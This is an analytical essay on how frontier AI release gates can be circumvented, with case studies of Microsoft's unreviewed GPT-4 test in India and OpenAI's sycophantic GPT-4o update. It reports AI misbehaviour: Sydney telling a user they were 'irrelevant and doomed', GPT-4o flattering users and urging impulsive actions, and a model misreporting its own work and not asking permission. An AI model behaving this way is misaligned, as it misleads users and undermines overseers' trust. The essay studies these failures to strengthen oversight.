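# How staged release and approval rules for frontier AI models can be circumvented

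## What a release gate is and how permitted steps can get past it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies usually give a new one to their own staff first, then to a few chosen customers, then to the public, deciding before each expansion whether to proceed. This practice is called staged release. A release gate is a rule that the model may not move to the next stage until specified evidence exists and a named person or body approves.

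A release gate can fail even when everyone obeys it. A company can take several steps, each of which the rule permits, and end up giving the model to users the rule was meant to keep waiting. These failures are harder to argue about than cases where someone ignores the gate, because the company can defend every step.

### From training to the public

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's software adjusts as it processes text and other data. Later training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. The developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training, so the version testers examine may differ from the one customers get.

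OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* splits a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model for practical work, while OpenAI tests its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) and watches its behaviour closely. External deployment adds the risk of misuse by outsiders.

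That last stage usually has several steps. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It planned to extend access over the following weeks to every approved customer of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised security work. Sometimes a government helps choose who gets access. OpenAI restricted access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relayed a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access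 customer by customer.

A gate can also come before any of this. In a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered this as early guidance and said it was still working on a framework to codify it.

Most gates are set out in a safety framework, the document in which a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Twelve companies had published one by the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. OpenAI has two. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the company's own approach to the gravest risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what California and the European Union require. The Preparedness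 Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The governance framework sets a lower threshold and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the Preparedness Framework requires added safeguards. The framework has two for each kind of risk, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment and, for cyber ability, safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. At Critical, it must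 halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the higher standard. Astra became the first model to get the Critical label in September 2026, as OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*.

These rules date from April 2025 and may not last much longer. In August 2026, OpenAI said that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that the company was rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

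The public mostly sees the outcome of this process in a system card (some developers say model card), the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes two internal reports, a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections work. Senior staff review both before the company decides whether to release the model. The system card describes that decision, and readers often have little other evidence of whether a gate applied at all.

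### The five parts of a gate

Every release gate has a trigger, an evidence requirement, a decision-maker, sometimes a waiting period, and a specific object that the approval covers. Each of these can have gaps that let permitted steps get past the gate.

The trigger is the condition that makes the gate apply. It is easy to define for a new model but harder for updates. Google DeepMind assesses the first external deployment of a new frontier model and reassesses later versions if they show "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Amazon re-evaluates before major updates that could meaningfully enhance a model's abilities. Naver, a South Korean company, aims for quarterly evaluations and brings them forward if performance has risen sixfold. A trigger based on an increase needs a baseline, the earlier model against which the developer measures the new one. The passage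 that METR quotes from Google DeepMind gives neither a figure nor a baseline. It does say that a material change may undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks, which suggests comparing the new version with whatever model that justification described. An update can avoid reassessment if a change that matters falls below the trigger. An average can also hide such a change. For example, if a model gains 30 points in cyberattack skill and loses 10 in each of three other subjects, its mean score over the four stays the same.

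Evidence can be a number or a judgement. xAI, for example, set itself a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark. OpenAI runs quick evaluations as proxies for dangerous ability, compares the results with levels it fixed beforehand, and then makes what it calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence. A fixed number is easier for an outsider to check, but a developer can meet it while missing dangers the benchmark doesn't test. Judgement can account for those dangers but gives the developer more room to decide in its own favour. The most common gap is the use of old evidence for a new model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework openly allows this, since it covers only deployments that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. This avoids needless repetition when the old report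 still fits, but a developer that wrongly decides it fits could release a model on outdated evidence.

At OpenAI, Naver and Cohere, the people who approve a release work for, or sit on the board of, the company that wants to release the model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee provides oversight. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist. If an engineer or a product team concludes that an update is too minor to trigger the gate, the people responsible for approving releases never hear of it.

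Fixed waiting periods are not among the nine elements that METR found in company frameworks. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments before "or concurrently with" deploying a new model, so the developer can publish the summaries and launch the model at the same time. Where a waiting period does exist, a developer can get around it if the period keeps running while the model changes.

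Outsiders most easily overlook the exact object being approved. Users receive a particular checkpoint with particular instructions, tools and filters, all of which people refer to as "the model". Developers also have a good reason to test a different version from the one they release. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities on a version that hardly ever refuses a request, because a determined attacker may find a way round the refusals, and this can require a separate variant of the model. Someone then has to justify using those test results to judge the released version. The approval leaves a gap if it names a product without specifying which version and tools it covers.

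### A rule for steps, an aim for the whole

These gaps share a pattern that can be written in symbols. Let a state be a full description of the situation at one moment, including which version is out, who can use it, and which tests it has had. A path is a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. The rule, *P*, applies to one step at a time, and *P*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ) is true when the rule permits the move from *s*ᵢ₋₁ to *s*ᵢ. The aim, *Q*, applies only to the first and last states, and *Q*(*s*₀, *s*ₙ) is true when the people who wrote the rule would accept the overall change from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ.

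A loophole exists if, for some path, *P*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ) is true at every step *i* from 1 to *n* but *Q*(*s*₀, *s*ₙ) is false.

The definition doesn't consider motive, so a company can use a loophole by accident, and the loophole exists even if nobody has used it. The definition also doesn't settle what *Q* is, and people disagree about that in practice. Companies write *P* down in some detail, as in OpenAI's list of the deployments its framework covers. *Q* tends to appear in introductions, as in OpenAI's promise not to deploy models at the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Anyone who alleges a loophole has to show what the aim was, and a company may honestly reply that it never had that aim.

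A rule is safe from this problem if it passes a two-part test. Taking no steps must satisfy the aim, and whenever the path so far satisfies the aim, it must still do so after any further step the rule permits. Every permitted path then satisfies the aim, however long it is. Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test because small differences add up.

Suppose a developer requires a full evaluation whenever a new version scores more than 10 points above the previous release on a test of dangerous ability. The rule is meant to keep the developer from releasing any version that scores more than 10 points above the last fully evaluated one. The developer starts with a fully evaluated model that scores 50, then releases three upgrades.

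| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully evaluated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | – | – |
| First upgrade | 58 | 8 | 8 |
| Second upgrade | 66 | 8 | 16, so a full evaluation takes place |
| Third upgrade | 74 | 8 | 8, measured from 66 |

The rule as written uses only the gains in the third column. Each gain is 8, so the gate never applies, and the three upgrades add 24 points of new ability without being tested. If the baseline is instead the last fully evaluated model, as in the fourth column, the second upgrade is 16 points above the starting model and triggers the test. If it passes, 66 becomes the new baseline, and the third upgrade is released with 8 points of untested gain.

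If a rule compares each release only with the previous one and allows a gain of up to *t* points without a full evaluation, *n* releases can add up to *n* × *t* untested points. With a 10-point limit, ten upgrades of exactly 10 points each would add 100 points without a full evaluation. If the rule instead compares each release with the last fully evaluated model, the untested gain never exceeds *t*, however many releases there are. The developer then has to keep a record of that model's score.

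In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was current when METR made its comparison, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. A fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure of the scale of a model's training) was enough to qualify. This baseline is harder to get past than one that compares each model with its immediate predecessor. Two successive threefold rises add up to a ninefold rise and trigger the assessment, whereas the predecessor rule would let both through. Anthropic also required an assessment after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, and admitted that it used calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. That seems sensible, since a time limit catches gradual improvements that a benchmark misses, though it cannot catch a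 large jump in the second month.

The other worked example concerns delay. A rule requires a 30-day review before release. The developer submits version A for testing on day 0. On day 29 the developer changes the model, perhaps by training it further or connecting it to new tools, which produces version B. On day 30 the reviewers have found nothing alarming in A, so they approve, and the developer releases B.

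Each step is permitted. A developer may submit a model, and may improve it during the review if the rule doesn't prohibit it. Thirty days passed, and the approval came before the release. But if the aim was to release only a model that reviewers had 30 days to examine, this sequence violates it, because nobody has examined B for more than a day. The same fault occurs in computer security when a program checks a file and then opens it a moment later, after someone has swapped the contents.

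The approval covers A, and extending it to B requires a further argument, even if the developer had an excellent reason for the change. The change on day 29 might have closed a security hole that the reviewers had pointed out, and a rule that sent every such repair back to day 0 would penalize developers for fixing things.

### Loophole, breach, reinterpretation, amendment

Only some ways of getting past a release gate are loopholes, but people making accusations in this field often don't distinguish between the kinds. To see the differences, suppose a developer's policy lets staff pilot an unapproved model with up to 1,000 users and requires the safety committee's approval for anything larger.

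The developer opens 50 pilots with 1,000 different users each. Every pilot is within the limit, but together they have 50,000 people using a model that the committee has never reviewed. This loophole may be unplanned, if 50 teams each started a pilot without knowing about the others.

Suppose instead that it opens one pilot to 5,000 people without asking anyone. The rule forbids this step, so we don't need a theory of paths and aims to call it a breach.

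It could also open the same pilot to 5,000 people and explain that "user" means a customer organisation, of which there are only 40. This is a reinterpretation, in which the party bound by a rule adopts a reading under which the rule does not apply. The reading may be right, since the people who drafted the policy may have meant organisations, but if they didn't, the pilot breaches the rule. An outsider who has only the published text often cannot tell which is the case.

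Finally, the developer might follow its own procedure for revising the policy, raise the limit to 10,000, and open the pilot to 5,000 people a week later. This is an amendment, and the developer has neither broken nor stretched the policy, though critics may still have a fair complaint about the timing.

Each case calls for a different repair. After a breach, the rule itself may be fine, and the company needs a way to detect violations and some consequence for whoever ignored the rule. Penalties do little about a loophole, since nobody did anything forbidden. The rule has to change, here by counting users across all pilots together. Defining "user" in advance and having somebody outside the product team settle doubts helps prevent convenient readings. For amendments, the procedure for changing the rule should specify who must agree, how much notice the public gets, and whether a new limit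 can apply to a model already waiting at the gate. A company that mistakes a breach for a loophole will rewrite a rule that was fine, and its staff may go on ignoring the new one. Disciplining the 50 teams without changing how users are counted would leave the next 50 pilots just as permissible.

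## Release through a partner: Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022, some people in India who used Bing, Microsoft's search engine, received answers from an early version of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI didn't announce until March 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to review such models before release, but it had not reviewed this one. Microsoft first denied that the test used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that it used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's review. Accounts still conflict over who at OpenAI knew, and it is unclear whether the test broke a rule or fell into a gap between two rules.

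### The joint safety board

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI develops those models on Microsoft's computers. According to a paper Microsoft wrote on its safety policies for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the two companies set up the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021 (Microsoft, 2023). They jointly defined capability thresholds, and models that reach them go to the board for review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment normally means use in a product built on the model, such as Microsoft's Bing.

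For each review, teams from the companies document how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They draw on adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and sometimes on outside evaluators. Reviewers also have to find out what the model can do. Microsoft then reviews the finished product by itself, because it can add filters at that stage and check whether they work.

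Microsoft wrote that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had been through the joint review. So the board did review GPT-4, but only after some users in India had access to it.

### What users in India encountered

The Verge reported in February 2023 that Microsoft had been testing chatbots in Bing since 2017 and by 2021 was moving towards a single bot, code-named Sydney. It began testing Sydney in India in late 2020. OpenAI shared its next-generation model with Microsoft only in the summer of 2022, so the Indian test must have run on something older than GPT-4 for well over a year. People familiar with the project told The Verge that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022, which would fit a change of model around then but doesn't prove one.

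On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. Willison (2023) pointed out the timing when the thread resurfaced. When Gupta mentioned reporting the chatbot, it allegedly replied that no one would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled the replies other users received three months later.

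Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The forum's support agent asked whether the post was about Bing, according to Semafor.

Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023, and within days people were publishing strange and hostile conversations with it. In the best known, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Soon afterwards, Ben Schmidt, who worked at the mapping company Nomic, found the Indian thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

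Microsoft officially said that month that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. This was accurate about the start of the test but omitted which model it was using by the end. Both companies declined to say whether the model OpenAI had shared was GPT-4, according to *Microsoft quietly tested its "Sydney" Bing chatbot for years* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft confirmed in mid-March that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, but this concerned the February launch, not the India test. Anyone following the story in 2023 could know that Microsoft had tested a chatbot in India and that users had complained about it, but the test's link to GPT-4 and to a missed review came out later.

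### The charge, the denial and the reversal

The link became public in June 2024, when Roose (2024) reported the complaints of a group of current and former OpenAI employees. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, said some colleagues believed Microsoft's Indian test contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft lacked the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

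Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied Kokotajlo's complaint. He said the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, with approval from a predecessor of the safety board. The denial was briefly effective. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* told readers hoping for dramatic allegations that they would probably be disappointed, since Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint and Microsoft denied it.

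Microsoft then reversed itself. Shaw said the company had looked into it further and confirmed a "small flight" in Bing, in which some results came from an early form of GPT-4. Microsoft uses "flight" to mean a trial of a feature on a fraction of its users. Shaw said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

Shaw's statement settles the main question, because Microsoft had strong reasons not to make it. But if Bing mixed results from early GPT-4 with results from other models, the statement doesn't show which model insulted Gupta. The November complaint may therefore be a record of unreviewed GPT-4 misbehaving, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

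OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, gave the group a more general reply, saying the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems".

### Who at OpenAI knew

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which added details about OpenAI's board of directors. (The board of directors is separate from the joint safety board, though later coverage sometimes confuses the two.) According to the passage, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took Tasha McCauley, then a director, aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the episode "was kind of completely ignored".

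It is unclear when Altman learned of the test. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the Indian deployment was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though they reinstated him days later. If that is right, McCauley must have heard about the test before that month.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), an Indian newspaper's summary of the investigation, reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded anyway. If so, Microsoft overrode a warning, which is more serious than forgetting to submit a form. But the claim is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account, in which the safety board heard of the test only after users noticed odd behaviour, and with Madhyamam's own statement that OpenAI's leadership did not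 know at the time. These accounts could all be true if someone lower down at OpenAI objected without telling the board or the leadership.

The claim could also come from confusion with a different warning, about the wider launch. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) relayed a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing. Madhyamam also places Microsoft's admission after the New Yorker article, although Shaw had made it to the New York Times after Roose's article appeared in 2024. I would not rely much on Madhyamam's account of who advised what.

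The test came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board evaluated it. Courthouse News reported that she took this as a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes. In the reported exchanges, OpenAI's lawyers did not dispute that the test took place. They got Campbell to agree that building advanced AI probably required a lot of money, and that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft's lawyers mostly stayed out of the dispute and reminded the jury that much of the quarrel between Musk and Altman predated Microsoft's involvement.

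### A breach, a loophole, or some of each

Two ordinary decisions produced this result. OpenAI gave a business partner early access to an unreleased model, which a partner needs to have a product ready at launch. Microsoft then tried the model on a small share of its users, as search companies routinely do with new features. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, who told Axios in February 2023 that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". Sydney had already been running in India for nearly two years when OpenAI shared the model, so the engineers who mixed in the new results may have thought they were adjusting an old test. No source shows that anyone at Microsoft meant to bypass the safety board.

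The second decision looks forbidden, which would make this a breach rather than a loophole in the sense used earlier, a set of permitted steps with a forbidden result. Microsoft's description of the remit covers downstream deployment, and putting a partner's model into a public search engine is a clear example of that. The description contains no exception for small tests. Shaw's remark about later approval also suggests a breach, since there would have been little reason to approve the test afterwards if nobody thought it needed approval. The OpenAI employee who spoke to McCauley also called it a breach.

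The test may not have needed the board's review. The board's remit covered only models above a capability threshold, and an early version of GPT-4 might have fallen below it, or Microsoft's product team might have assumed that it did. One purpose of the review was to find out what a model could do, so the companies might have needed the review to learn whether it was required. Microsoft also published its description of the remit in October 2023, about a year after the test, and the wording in force in 2022 may have been narrower. Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" of the safety board is odd, because Microsoft dates the joint board's processes to 2021. Perhaps the processes existed before the board took its later form, in which case its authority over a Bing experiment in 2022 may have been vague.

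On balance I think this was a breach, at least of the rule as Microsoft later described it. Microsoft has not publicly argued otherwise. It first said the event hadn't happened, then said the test was small and the board approved it later. A small test can do less harm, and the harm on record is slight. Late approval is a weaker defence because it can justify continuing a test, but it doesn't protect the people who used the model before anyone had reviewed it.

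There was also a loophole one step earlier, because OpenAI could hand the model to Microsoft without breaking any known rule. Once Microsoft had it, the review depended on somebody in a product team remembering that a joint board existed and deciding that a limited experiment counted as a deployment. The handover therefore made possible a breach that OpenAI might not hear about for weeks.

Because it missed the review, Microsoft also lost one of the intended benefits of staged release. Its 2023 paper listed releasing Bing's chatbot in increments as a way to deal with emerging problems before a broader launch. During the small early test in India, at least two users reported a serious problem on Microsoft's own forum, but the executive responsible didn't know about the reports when similar behaviour reached the front page of the New York Times in February. A review before the test might not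 have predicted Sydney's hostile replies, but it would at least have made someone responsible for reading the complaints.

### What would have closed the gap

The rule should have required the board to approve a model before anyone outside the two companies received its output, whichever company ran the product and however few people took part. This would include adding the model to a product that was already running. Nobody would have to measure the model's abilities or decide whether a flight is a release to know that the rule applied. In India, the rule would have required approval before Bing returned its first result from early GPT-4.

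There is a case for a lighter review of small live tests, because they can reveal problems that laboratories miss. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like those in Roose's published conversation with the chatbot "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may well be right, and a full review before every trial would leave reviewers guessing about behaviour that only real users bring out. Microsoft would still need approval before each trial, but the board could grant it on a few pages of evidence for, say, 1,000 users over two weeks, provided that a named person collects complaints and sends them to the board.

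A written rule would still have relied on the product team remembering it, so the companies also needed a technical hold. OpenAI could have issued credentials that worked only for named testers inside Microsoft, and separate credentials for public traffic once the board recorded its approval. An engineer who connected the model to Bing too early would then have got an error message. This method works well if the partner reaches the model through OpenAI's servers, but less well if the partner has its own copy of the weights or controls the machines, and OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's infrastructure. In that case, the hold has to be built into Microsoft's own release system, which would block any model that lacked the board's approval, and OpenAI would need access to the logs to check that it did.

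Outsiders can't easily tell how far the companies have moved in this direction. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the joint board's process to evolve. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* has a chapter on how the company decides to release AI systems and models, including a section on deployment safety. OpenAI's current framework, described earlier, keeps release decisions inside the company. It is unclear whether the joint board still has to approve a new OpenAI model before Microsoft's users can try it.

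## Small changes that add up: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, its default model. Four days later it began withdrawing that version because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it, whereas Microsoft's Indian test went ahead without the joint board's review. Most of OpenAI's checks gave good results, but none of them measured this fault.

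Researchers use the word sycophancy for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two posts on the episode, that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

### Four days in April

The new version reached everyone by Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. As a joke, one user pitched a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT saw potential in the plan (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

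By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of them, then released it to everyone else within two days, so there was no intermediate stage in which a few million people could have complained before the full release.

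OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. Its *Model Release Notes* list general updates in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. It is unclear whether the count of five includes April. Users saw the same model name throughout. OpenAI told them that the August version was "not a new frontier-class model" and that it couldn't yet describe exactly how the answers differed. The January version used more emojis. OpenAI described April's changes to the model's manner as "subtle".

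### What the reviewers knew

To make an update, OpenAI tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated the result. OpenAI described several kinds of check:

- Staff ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat performance.
- Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. They called these "vibe checks".
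- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Potentially frontier models also faced tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks.
- In A/B tests, a small share of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with other users'.

OpenAI also measured hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to stop a launch. Its release process had no sycophancy test, even though its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out that its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

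For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The offline evaluations also looked good.

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which some testers felt the model was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI did acknowledge that staff had been discussing the risk "for a while", so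 perhaps the team raised it on Slack without recording it as a test result. OpenAI's decision to override its staff is harder to excuse if they had correctly identified sycophancy than if they had only felt that something was off.

OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold an update that had scored well because testers had subjective concerns about it. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

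Those positive signals were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of this update, and its A/B tests measured the same ratings, among other things. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and the flattery then counts as an improvement in the A/B test. Picking the most popular of several candidates strengthens this effect. The expert testers, the only reviewers whose judgement didn't depend on what users liked, objected.

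Neither account shows anyone trying to get round the review. The people in charge followed the process, and it allowed them to launch. OpenAI had a commercial reason to favour HH, since the rate at which users returned had become an important internal measure, but that does not mean it wanted to evade a check.

### Why changes that pass alone can fail together

OpenAI explained that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI wrote that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

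A reward signal is a score that the training software gives to an answer. The software combines several such scores, giving each a weight, and adjusts the model to produce more of whatever gets the highest total. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 10 points more than a flattering one. Engineers then propose three new signals, each useful for some other purpose, and each happens to favour the flattering answer by 4 points. (These numbers are invented.)

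| New signals added | Frank answer's lead | Answer that training strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Frank |
| Any one | 6 | Frank |
| Any two | 2 | Frank |
| All three | −2 | Flattering |

A tester who tries each signal separately finds that the model still gives frank answers, and approves all three. Testing them in pairs gives the same result. The model changes its behaviour only when all three are combined, although the third signal is no worse than the first.

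In this example, a careful tester could have predicted the problem by recording the size of the lead, not just which answer won, because three separate drops of 4 points add up to more than 10. But adding up separate results works only if the changes don't affect one another. Suppose memory alone raises a flattery score by 1 point and user feedback alone raises it by 2, but a model with both tailors its answers to what each person likes to hear, which adds another 5. The total is 8, and testing each change by itself would not reveal the extra 5. OpenAI reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

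Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since ten optional changes can produce 1,024 versions. But the developer releases only one version and can test that one. OpenAI tested the combined model, HH, but didn't measure the property that had gone wrong. A review has to run the right tests on the version that will be released, and testing the components separately, however thoroughly, is no substitute for testing that version.

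OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and there is little evidence for it. The company hasn't published the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to retrain the model with one change removed at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a simpler cause, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, and the company's first post likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A sycophancy test on that change alone could have caught the problem if user feedback was enough to cause it, but not if the fault required the combination of changes. A sycophancy test on the finished model would have worked in either case, which is a good reason to prefer it.

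### Going back to a version with the same fault

The sycophancy may also have built up over successive releases. While OpenAI was preparing the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality too sycophantic, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. OpenAI restored the March update, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported was one of the updates Altman meant. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose March's gains in maths, science and coding.

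OpenAI told users that the restored version, GG, was more balanced, which could be true compared with HH, the update it replaced. A reviewer who compared HH only with GG would have seen just the last part of the change, as in the earlier example where the baseline moves with every release.

This also affects how much harm one can attribute to the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The reporters described people using the chatbot for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer of 2025, mostly after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. Nothing they reported ties those cases to the four days when HH was available.

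### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its second post, OpenAI wrote that it had learned there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it had only rough measures or testers' impressions of them and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, introduce an optional "alpha" stage for volunteers in some cases, and explain known limitations whenever it announced an incremental update.

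The best evidence that the company kept the first promise came in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less prone to laziness but had got worse at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Good results in some areas didn't outweigh doubts about the model's behaviour, as they had with HH. But GPT-6.1 Astra was a prominent new model, so holding it back is little evidence of how OpenAI reviews a routine change of tone.

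Routine changes to OpenAI's models have had unintended effects. In June 2025, according to its release notes, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant only to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content after users already had the model. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced two settings for how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on a question and unintentionally reduced a third. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later.

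OpenAI at first followed through on explaining limitations. When it updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it warned of occasional drops in audio quality and of stray sounds resembling adverts or gibberish. In 2026 it announced changes to the tone or style of its Instant models in February, twice in March, and in May, each time without listing any known limitations in the release notes. It may have published some elsewhere, but the notes covered only the improvements and, in May, the upcoming removal of a writing and coding feature called canvas.

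Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time but restored it for paying customers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The model still scored highest for sycophancy among the company's models, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report. So better tests may have helped OpenAI build a less sycophantic successor, but GPT-4o remained available for more than nine months after the rollback.

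### Tested checkpoints and released ones

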